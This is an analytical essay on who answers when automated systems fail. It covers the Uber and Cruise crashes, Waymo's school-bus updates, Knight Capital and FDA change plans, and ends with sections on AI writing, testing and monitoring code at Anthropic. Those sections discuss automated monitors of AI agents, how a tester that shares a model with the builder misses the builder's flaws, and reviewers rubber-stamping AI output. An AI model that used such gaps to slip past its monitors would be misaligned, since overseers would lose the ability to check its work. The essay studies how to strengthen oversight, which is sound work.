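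Complacency helps explain Vasquez's inattention but does less to excuse it. Someone's mind could easily wander after 73 laps, but she chose to put on a television show, and Uber prohibited phone use. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for more than 26 seconds straight. The research on complacency also counts against Uber, because a company that employs 254 of these drivers can expect some of them to stop watching. Uber had cameras that could have caught this. Instead, it gave Vasquez a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

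When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. New cameras alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. These measures treat inattention as a predictable hazard rather than relying on telling people to concentrate harder. They also give someone a new duty to act on the reports.

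### The crash in San Francisco

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had no safety driver in the car that hit a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver had hit her first, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and fled. The robotaxi braked but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

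Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case it was dangerous because a person was under the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to leave the lane when it should have stayed still. Any company that programs its cars to pull over after a collision needs a reliable way to detect a person underneath.

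The software carried out the manoeuvre without instruction or approval from Cruise's remote staff. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response, found that the first video clip the staff received showed the collision but not the dragging. Because they did not yet know about the dragging, they could hardly have prevented the injury it caused.

People had much more control over what happened next. By the following day, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, according to Quinn Emanuel. In meetings with regulators, Cruise representatives tried to show the full video but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff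 had set out to deceive them. Cruise was paying for the investigation, so that conclusion should be treated with some caution.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing safety and misrepresentation. The state's utilities commission later fined the company $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and the Justice Department deferred prosecution in exchange. Cruise's chief executive had resigned a year earlier, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

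Cruise was fined for what its staff told regulators or failed to tell them, but not for deciding that its cars should pull over by default. Cruise changed the software in a recall, but the public record doesn't identify anyone who had to justify the original decision.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

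The Tempe crash partly fits this. Vasquez had less control than an ordinary driver, since the car was steering and gave her almost no warning, and she alone faced prosecution for a crash that many of Uber's decisions had contributed to. But she could control whether she looked at the road, which was her main duty. A pure case would be a driver who watched carefully and still had no time to respond. The unfairness is less that she was blamed than that so little criminal blame reached anyone else. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* quotes Sumwalt calling both her actions and the software's "symptoms of a deeper problem".

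The San Francisco crash does not fit this pattern well, because nobody was in the driver's seat to take the blame and the authorities did not put it on the remote staff. Cruise and its leaders bore most of the consequences. The human driver who hit the woman first deserves blame for that collision and for fleeing, but had no part in the robotaxi's decision to pull over.

Even when a robotaxi has no driver, blame may fall on an individual worker rather than the company. Remote agents are now the people closest to many of a robotaxi's mistakes, and their answers are logged under their names. An agent who had a few seconds to judge an unclear image of a school bus would be convenient to blame. The companies refuse to release their incident records, so outsiders can't easily tell whether this is already happening.

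### When approval becomes a signature

A person can also lose control while formally approving every decision. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes this risk when AI agents write software. An engineer has to approve each change before it goes live, but the agents can produce changes faster than anyone can understand them.

Romanchuk and Bondar compare the number of decisions that need approval in a given period (G) with the number that a reviewer can properly check in that period (H). As long as G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand each decision and answer for it. Once G is far above H, the reviewer still has the authority to approve decisions but lacks the time to understand them. They call the result a responsibility vacuum, meaning that a decision took effect although nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it.

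An engineer who spends six hours a day on reviews and needs 20 minutes to understand a change can review 18 changes a day (H). If ten agents each produce 12 changes a day, the total (G) is 120, and the engineer has three minutes for each. Checking them properly would take 40 hours of work every day, or about seven reviewers. If there is only one, most approvals will be based on a summary or passed tests, but the log will look the same as if the engineer had read every line.

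The usual response is to add automated tests, but Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this makes the problem worse. Test results are quicker to read than code, so busy reviewers rely on them and gradually become less familiar with the code. They see this as an unavoidable result of too much work, not as complacency, which a better-trained or more diligent reviewer might resist.

The paper offers an argument but no data. Its code examples are schematic, and Romanchuk and Bondar maintain that their conclusion follows from their assumptions without empirical testing. That is fair for the basic arithmetic, since nobody can do 40 hours of reviewing in a six-hour day. But the claim that more tests weaken review needs data, because tests that reject bad changes early also leave fewer changes for the engineer to read. Which effect is larger depends on the tests and the team.

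Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that past some threshold, real checking becomes impossible, even in part. This seems too strong. The engineer could read the 18 riskiest changes properly and let the other 102 through on the tests alone, as long as the company admits this. They propose limiting the agents' output, making someone answer for whole batches of changes, or letting the system act on its own authority while the organisation accepts the consequences. Reading a sample works well with the second remedy, because the person who answers for the batch can use the sample to judge the rest.

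Overloaded staff can fall behind on requests or approve them without checking. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars waited for answers, so the backlog caused congestion. An engineer under pressure to release software is more likely to clear the backlog by clicking "approve". Managers who set up a system that depends on human answers are also choosing which of these failures will happen on a busy day.

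Records can also go unread when people have time to check a sample of them. Uber's Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for its 254 drivers, or about 16 drivers each. No supervisor could have watched all the video, but watching five minutes from each driver would have taken 80 minutes. Vasquez spent almost a third of her last trip looking down. If she had done the same on earlier shifts, even that small a sample might have caught the habit.

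## Updates: who answers when the system changes after approval

A supervisor who spots a bad habit on video can correct one driver. A fault in a robotaxi's software is in every car running that release, and the company corrects them all with an update. This can make thousands of cars safer within days, but a bad update can make them all more dangerous, and the people who approved the earlier version never examined the update.

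### From a fault to a new release

Waymo's repair of the school-bus fault shows the decisions involved. In its recall report to NHTSA, the company dated most of the steps and named two internal committees, but no individuals:

| Step | What someone has to decide | What Waymo did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Do the incidents point to a fault? | Monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October |
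| Change | How urgent is a repair? | The Field Safety Committee ordered a "hotfix" on 30 October, outside the normal release schedule |
| Test | Is the new version better, and is anything else worse? | Waymo validated the hotfix but did not say who judged the results |
| Release | How many cars get it, and how fast? | All 3,067 cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November |
| Withdraw | What would make staff halt or reverse the release? | Not stated |

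A staged release exposes a few cars to a new fault before it reaches the rest. Waymo's faulty release dated from 20 August and reached most of the fleet in mid-September, but Waymo did not know of any incident until after that.

The fault was probably too rare for a small first stage to reveal. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Investigation*, the notice that opened its school-bus inquiry. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault came over about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. If 5% of the fleet had received the release first, those cars would have driven 100,000 miles a week and received one such citation every 12 weeks. Some incidents led to no citation, so the fault occurred more often than this. Still, whoever sets the length of a stage decides how rare a fault must be to go undetected.

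On 2 December the second committee, the Safety Board, considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and decided to conduct a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last car had received the new software. Self-certification allows a company to report such a change after making it.

### Driving on until the repair is ready

Leaving a system unchanged, or keeping it in service while engineers work on a fix, is also a decision. On 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, demanded that Waymo stop operating there from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Waymo "disagreed". Four days after the demand, an NHTSA official asked the company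 whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Atlanta's district also asked Waymo not to offer rides at pickup and drop-off times (Education Week, 2026).

Waymo could argue that a pause would put its passengers into cars driven by people, who also pass school buses. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations that school year, only 24 of them to Waymo. But about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second violation, a police official said in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. A fine usually corrects only the driver who gets it. Because Waymo's cars share software, the company can apply what it learns from one citation to all of them, and people can reasonably expect it to do so quickly.

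The case for a pause was strongest between October, when engineers knew the cause, and 17 November, when the last car received the repair. Waymo has accepted such restrictions in another case, keeping its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA recorded those limits as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final remedy.

### Violations after the repair

Austin had documented 19 violations by 20 November. Five came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that the updates were in place, though it had only begun installing them that day. The later cases are harder to explain. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo had received its 20th Austin citation by 1 December. More followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

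In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported another violation on 25 March 2026.

The rate of recorded violations in Austin fell, from 19 in about three months to five in the next eight weeks, which included the winter holidays. The August release may not have caused all of them. Waymo linked only 12 citations to it, fewer than Austin alone had recorded, and the district's videos go back to the first week of classes in August, before most of the fleet had the release. The safety researcher Philip Koopman asked whether the behaviour was new or had been happening all along (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

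At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January, two months after the repair, a remote agent gave the wrong answer that Senator Markey's staff described. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Michigan, who replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Testing the repaired software alone could not have caught this error, because the agent made it.

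NHTSA opened its review on 6 November 2026 because a large share of the incidents happened after the repair. The period after the repair was much longer than the one before it, so the repair may still have made a difference. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The company may have fixed exactly the fault its engineers found. But parents wanted the cars to quit passing stopped buses, whatever the cause, so the people who approve such a repair should test whether the cars still do it. Here, they could have checked every recorded encounter with a stopped bus, including those in which the car sent a request for help.

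### How much of the old record still counts

An update also raises the question of whether miles driven on the old software count as evidence for the new version. Suppose a company's cars have driven 274 million miles on old software and then one million on a new release, all without a death. If none of the old miles count, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the new version's fatality rate at about 3 per million miles, or 300 per 100 million, which is some 275 times the benchmark of 1.09.

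The company can't wait for better evidence, because at two million miles a week it would need more than two and a half years to drive 275 million miles on one release. The faulty Waymo release had been in wide use for only about two months when the company finished replacing it.

Statisticians sometimes deal with older data by giving it a weight w between 0 and 1. The bound then becomes

p ≈ 3 / (new miles + w × old miles)

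| Weight on the old miles | Miles that count | Upper bound on deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 275 million | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 138 million | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 28.4 million | 11 |
| 0 | 1 million | 300 |

The choice of w therefore matters far more than the extra million miles. A company that advertises its total mileage after an update has in effect set w to 1, perhaps without anyone deciding to.

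One reason to count miles driven before an update is that the update leaves much of the system unchanged. New route-planning software, for instance, doesn't alter the brakes. But software parts affect each other in ways that are easy to overlook. Waymo's August change to its prediction software caused harm through the existing feature for making way for buses. Engineers who want to keep the old evidence have to find and retest every function that uses the changed part's output.

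A direct comparison is often more convincing. Engineers can run both versions on the same recorded journeys and look for differences. The new version can fail only where the old one failed too, or where the two behave differently, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate at which the versions differ

If the versions behave identically over 10 million replayed miles, the 3/n rule puts the last term below about 30 differences per 100 million miles. Most differences would not kill anyone, and if at most one in 100 would, the update adds no more than 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles. That is a much tighter bound than one million miles of new driving can provide.

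Most updates are supposed to change something, so the comparison will usually show differences. If there are 500, people can examine each one and judge whether the new behaviour is better.

This method depends on the "one in 100" assumption, which somebody has to defend, and on recordings that contain only situations the old cars encountered. When the new version brakes where the old one drove on, the recording no longer shows how the driver behind would have reacted, so engineers have to simulate that reaction.

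In 2021, the FDA cleared a changed version of IDx-DR, relying partly on the original trial. That was reasonable to the extent that the changes did not affect the diagnosis.

### One server out of eight

Even a well-tested new version provides no protection where the old one is still running. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, reconstructed the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

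Knight's software took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the exchanges. To join a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold, and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled.

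Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders that customers had not asked for. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares.

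Senior staff could see a large position building up in one account. Knight had given that account a $2 million limit but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them.

Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders carrying the reused flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Returning to an earlier version is often the safest response to a bad update, but someone has to check beforehand that the earlier version still works with whatever else has changed.

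### Why Knight answered for trades nobody approved

The SEC could hold Knight responsible even though no person had approved the unwanted trades. Its market access rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. The SEC found that Knight had been breaking this rule since at least 14 July 2011, more than a year before the loss, so the firm would have been in breach even if the technician had updated all eight servers.

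The SEC identified several missing precautions. A simple double-check could have revealed the missed server. If Knight had monitored the warning emails, staff could have found the fault before the market opened. A retest in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg no longer counted properly. Knight also had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

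Managers had received a warning the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight made changes to prevent a repeat of that mistake but, according to the SEC, didn't consider whether it could block erroneous orders from other systems.

The rule also requires the chief executive to certify the controls every year. Knight's chief executive had signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than saying its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error but still counted it as a violation. Having to sign gives a senior person a reason to ask what the controls cover, but nobody at Knight had assessed what would happen if the order router malfunctioned.

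Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC 2013). The order was against the firm, not the technician. This seems right, because anyone can miss one server in eight, and Knight could have made that mistake harmless at little cost. But a fine on the firm doesn't settle which managers were to blame, or directly help the other investors who traded at worse prices because of Knight's orders.

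### Stopping and starting again

Knight's staff didn't disconnect the system soon enough. Waymo has repeatedly restricted its service while preparing a change, and then had to decide when to lift the restriction.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars responded to closures, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA. The committee restricted freeway driving again after construction-zone incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo started installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June.

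In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken "effective corrective actions", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

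Waymo then stopped its freeway service in other states too. It has filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes but is still developing the remedy, The Straits Times reported.

In June, Waymo decided for itself that its repair was good enough, but the problem came back. That justifies California's change, which gives the decision to the DMV. The DMV still has to decide what evidence is enough. A few weeks of clean tests would prove little, because the November incidents came more than four months after Waymo resumed freeway driving. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported a falling overall crash rate, but that would also prove little, because it is a poor measure of safety in construction zones.

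### Changes approved in advance

A regulator could insist on approving every update before release. This would catch some bad changes but also delay fixes, and software companies may want to release several versions a year. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA another option for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application for each.

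The FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose the maker of an eye-screening program like IDx-DR, which the FDA first authorised for a single camera model, wants to add two more. Its plan might contain:

- Changes: retrain the software to read images from two named cameras, for the same patients and the same disease.
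- Protocol: photograph 400 new patients with each camera, have experts grade the images without seeing the software's answers, and release the new version only if its sensitivity and specificity stay above stated limits.
- Assessment: a new camera may produce more unusable images, so clinics must be ready to retake photographs or refer more patients.

The maker can release the new version under the plan only if it meets the limits. Adding glaucoma detection would fall outside the plan because it would give the software a new purpose, so the maker would need to return to the FDA. A maker that departs from the protocol also loses the plan's protection. The Pentagon similarly sends a weapon back to senior officials if it changes too much. The EU's AI Act does not treat changes that a provider settled in advance as substantial modifications.

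Under such a plan, the FDA is responsible for judging whether the protocol would catch a dangerous change, while the maker is responsible for following the protocol honestly and for the version it releases. The FDA does not have to see that version before patients encounter it, so the protocol's details matter a great deal.

The protocol can let a program get gradually worse even if every update passes. If each version may be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the previous one, a program that started at 87% sensitivity could be down to 77% after five updates. The protocol should therefore compare each version with the one the FDA examined.

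A bad version can also pass the test by luck. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing and a company tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, assuming the attempts are independent. The plan can limit the number of attempts or require new test patients for each, and the company should keep a record of the versions that failed.

### Systems that keep learning

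A change control plan works best when someone finishes a new version and tests it before release. A system with continual learning keeps adjusting its parameters in response to what it encounters in use. Its software changes slightly from day to day, and copies in two hospitals can become different, so there may be no release for anyone to approve.

The simplest answer is to separate learning from use. The company collects new data, trains a copy in the background, then freezes and tests it before putting it into service. Each frozen copy goes through approval like any ordinary update. This makes the system adapt more slowly, which could matter for a program that detects new kinds of fraud but matters much less for one that detects a slowly developing eye disease.

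If the deployed system keeps learning, people have to approve the learning process. They decide which data it may learn from, how far it may change, which limits it can't alter, and what will trigger a return to an earlier version. Fixed limits are especially useful because they don't depend on how the learning turns out. A trading program might learn a new strategy every day while a separate, fixed check rejects any order above the firm's financial limit. Such a check would have helped Knight even if no one had understood Power Peg.

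Diagnosis is harder to protect this way, because a check can flag an oversized order but not a wrong "no disease" result. Continual learning is therefore easier to justify where someone can recognise a harmful output without redoing the task.

Incomplete data can also make an updating system worse. Eye-screening software might, for example, learn from specialists' reports on the patients it refers. In the IDx-DR trial, the software wrongly flagged 65 people and missed 25. A program learning only from referrals would receive corrections for the 65 false alarms but not for the 25 misses, because the patients it cleared would not see a specialist. It would learn to flag fewer people, and its record would appear to improve while it missed more disease. The designers could prevent this by also sending a random sample of cleared patients to a specialist.

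Such a sample also lets someone monitor the system, but slowly. Suppose a clinic screens 10 patients a day, about a quarter of them have the disease, and the software misses 13% of those. If specialists examine one in ten of the patients it clears, they will find a missed case about every six weeks. If the software starts missing twice as many, half a year of checks will turn up about eight missed cases instead of four, a difference that could still be due to chance. A hundred clinics running identical software could pool their results and notice the change within a week or two. If each clinic's copy has learned separately, pooling can't show which ones have become worse.

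Learning in use also changes what the deployer is responsible for. A clinic that buys fixed software has to use it as intended, but if the software learns from the clinic's patients, the clinic's habits also help to shape it. For example, staff who often skip the eye drops might teach it to accept poor images. They could hardly foresee this without a warning from the maker, who chose to let the software learn from them. The maker also has to save dated copies of the software so that if a patient loses their sight two years later, someone can test the version that cleared them.

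## When AI does the designing, testing and updating

Tracing responsibility back to earlier human decisions works only if people still make those decisions. At Knight Capital, engineers wrote the code that failed. But AI models now write much of the new software at some companies, test it, look for faults and fix them, and they also help build their own successors. A manager who approves a release may be approving work that no person did and hardly anyone has read.

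### What Anthropic counts

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

The percentage of code credited to AI depends on what is counted. Anthropic counts lines that went into production and that it can attribute to Claude. The remaining lines were not all written by people, because they include output from ordinary code-generating tools and some of Claude's work that the company's method misses. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. In January a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%, while Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said that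 AI wrote all of his code. Outside Anthropic, a study cited by Fortune put the share at about 29% for Python functions written in the United States and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

In September Anthropic published a similar measure for its AI research, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. None of the measured work was at AL5, where the AI would identify a problem, solve it and deploy the solution by itself.

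Anthropic rated its own work using Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't yet confirm these numbers, though they have reason to want to. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey it relied on was weak evidence. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic now plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

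### Writing, checking and releasing

Even an accurate figure for how much code AI writes would not show whether a human checks that code or authorises its release. A company can automate any one of these three jobs without automating the others.

Developers at a US Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to an official in GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. At that rate, people would still reject most of the code even if AI wrote every first draft. The high rejection rate may partly reflect a poor tool, but it is good evidence that the developers are able to refuse the tool's code.

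A lower share of AI-written code doesn't guarantee more human control. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners, including one at a company that makes airline crew-scheduling software. AI generates 22% of that company's production code. If nobody read that 22%, people would have less control over it than the Navy's developers have over theirs. They suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that trustworthiness depends on whether the authority a company gives AI matches the company's means of checking and overseeing AI.

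At Anthropic, much of the checking is now automated too. A Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it is merged into the codebase, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer overseeing the work thought it would have taken a person four years, and can hardly have studied every fix as closely as someone writing it would have. The errors became a thousand times rarer, which is good evidence that the fixes worked, but that drop would not reveal whether they had introduced a different kind of fault.

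The company also had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person. Whoever decides which cases count as urgent therefore has more influence over which agent actions go unchallenged than the people who review those 50 cases.

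Anthropic found no work at AL5, which is reassuring but means only that people were involved somewhere in each task. They may have set the goal and never looked at the result. In one project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of a performance gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Those two decisions shaped the work that followed, but the people who made them could not have predicted what the agents would try.

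### When the same model writes and checks

An automated check is most useful when it fails in different ways from the software it checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* examines what happens when generative models write a program, defend it and attack it to find its weaknesses. The models may share training data, an ancestor model, a vendor or tools, which the paper calls a shared generative substrate. A model that tends to write a certain kind of flaw probably also tends to treat that flaw as normal, so a related model may overlook it.

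For a task x, let b(x) be the probability that the builder introduces a flaw and t(x) the probability that the tester misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the probability that a flaw gets past both is

P(escape) = average b × average t + Cov(b, t)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when tasks that are hard for the builder are also hard for the tester. Suppose the builder leaves a flaw in 100 of 1,000 changes, and the tester misses 10% of the flaws that engineers plant to test it. If the two failed independently, the tester would miss about 10 of the builder's flaws. If it misses 30, the covariance is 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, which accounts for two-thirds of the missed flaws.

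The paper proposes to measure this with a ratio:

ρ = observed escape rate / (builder's flaw rate × tester's miss rate on planted flaws)

Here ρ is 0.03 / 0.01, or 3. A value of 1 means the two fail independently, and a value below 1 means the tester is especially good at catching this builder's mistakes. Engineers would have to measure ρ separately for each type of flaw, and again whenever either model changes. They would also need to report the miss rate, since a tester that misses every flaw, planted or not, has a ρ of 1.

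Anthropic has published only part of what this calculation needs. It says an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But it attributes the buggy code to its engineers, so the figure mostly measures how well Claude catches human mistakes. The rate at which Claude catches its own mistakes matters more now that it writes most of the code.

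*Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports no experiment. It states four hypotheses, including that ρ exceeds 1 when builder and tester share a substrate, and explains what evidence would refute each. It also cites suggestive results from other researchers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used five coding agents, running 23 different models, to produce 48 versions of the same program. The versions often failed together, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. A majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so variety helped, but the errors were far from independent. Another group found that a vote among five models achieved less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. Both studies were preprints when the paper cited them.

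Buying the AI tester from a different company may not make it much more independent of the AI designer, because many companies train their models on the same public code. Conventional tools are more independent. A proof checker, for example, applies fixed logical rules rather than patterns learned from code, though it can't check whether the specification itself is right.

Human reviewers may not be independent either, because reading the model's verdict first can lead them to adopt its assumptions. The paper therefore recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the model's, and suggests planting faults to check that they are paying attention. A reviewer who never overrules a model with a known error rate is probably not checking its verdicts.

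### Which actions need approval

The paper doesn't ask for a person to approve everything. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. Requiring approval at every step would sacrifice much of that speed. The paper instead sets the permitted autonomy for each kind of action:

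| What the AI may do | Main conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Mistakes are minor and easy to undo, an independent check exists, and attackers can't easily interfere | Ranking security alerts |
| Act within limits a person set earlier, while someone can intervene | The action is easy to undo or independently checkable, and there is no time for review | Blocking a suspicious connection for a limited time |
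| Act after a person approves | A mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and there is time for review | Changing the code that handles logins |
| Advise only | No good independent check exists, and either a mistake would be serious or attackers could interfere | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |

Only people may change the specification or the limits, accept the remaining risk, switch off a safeguard, or retrain or replace one of the models. Each system has a named owner, independent of the team that builds it, who answers for the outcome even when the AI acts alone.

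This is a sensible way to use scarce human attention, but it leaves each organisation to decide what counts as serious or easy to undo, so two companies could follow the same rules and allow very different things. Reversibility, which the paper considers the most important criterion, can also mislead. Knight could switch off its software, but that did not cancel the trades. The paper accepts that machines in the physical world, where people often can't undo an action, would need separate treatment.

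### The Pentagon keeps developers accountable

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction approved on 31 August and in force since 8 September, states that developers and their teams "remain fully accountable for the security, functionality, and integrity" of code they generate or modify with AI. They must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and put it through the same kind of review and testing as handwritten code. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

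Software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. With that record, an investigator could discover that the same model had written both a program and its tests.

The instruction prevents developers from blaming the AI and gives them a personal reason to read the code. But the document's rules on AI don't set a minimum review time or a maximum number of changes per reviewer, and it also tells teams to automate as much as they can. Developers could be fully accountable for code that their managers gave them no time to understand. The Department of War's own *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* warns that teams which adopt AI faster without better governance get "more output and more risk".

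Whether the instruction expressly requires a human to review AI-generated code also depends on which functions a team labels as critical. Other AI-generated code needs review too, but the instruction does not expressly require the reviewer to be human. Parts of the department can apply for exceptions to any of these rules.

### One person and a very large system

Software architects, who decide how a program's main parts fit together, have raised a related doubt. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) describes a 90-minute discussion that the three led with 22 people at a conference in Germany in July 2026. The group agreed that a human must always be accountable. One participant, speaking from a legal perspective, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish".

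Another participant thought nobody would accept one person answering for a huge system managed by AI. In their view, either the company supplying the AI would have to pay for the damage, or the operator would need enough staff to oversee the system properly. The remark came from a discussion rather than a survey, and at least 12 of the 22 participants were academics. It is still a good objection, because a named person can be as overloaded as any other reviewer.

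Vendor liability, which the maker of IDx-DR accepted, helps an injured person get compensation but doesn't give anyone the means to stop a bad change. More staff could stop one if they had time to review changes, but this remedy is more expensive and removes some of the savings that made the AI attractive.

Several architects argued that nobody needs to understand every line of code. One was comfortable not knowing how a component worked inside if it was well contained and its behaviour could be measured from outside. People already rely in this way on brakes and databases they didn't build. This approach works less well when a component can affect others in ways nobody has thought to measure, as Waymo's change to its prediction software did.

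The group also thought human decisions were moving into what it called the harness, meaning the instructions, company rules and checks that surround an AI model. At one participant's workplace, only people may edit the document that sets the main rules for both humans and AI. Another participant said "whoever did the harness, did the architecture". If so, people are still making important upstream decisions, often for many programs at once. But one participant said nobody yet knows how to test a harness except by looking at its output.

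### Authority, information and time

When supervision is reduced, a human still makes the decision only if an identifiable person has the authority, information and time to refuse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets similar conditions for human review.

Authority means that a refusal would have stopped the action. Information means knowing what kind of action it was, how often such actions go wrong and what harm they could do. Time means having long enough to use that information before the action took effect. An overloaded engineer with three minutes for each change has the authority to refuse it but not enough time to assess it.

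Under the test, a person counts as having made the decision only if they knew about the kind of action that caused the harm. Without this requirement, almost everything would count as a human decision. For example, a chief executive who approved the use of AI coding tools knew that the company used AI and had the authority and plenty of time to say no, so the executive would count as having decided every line of code.

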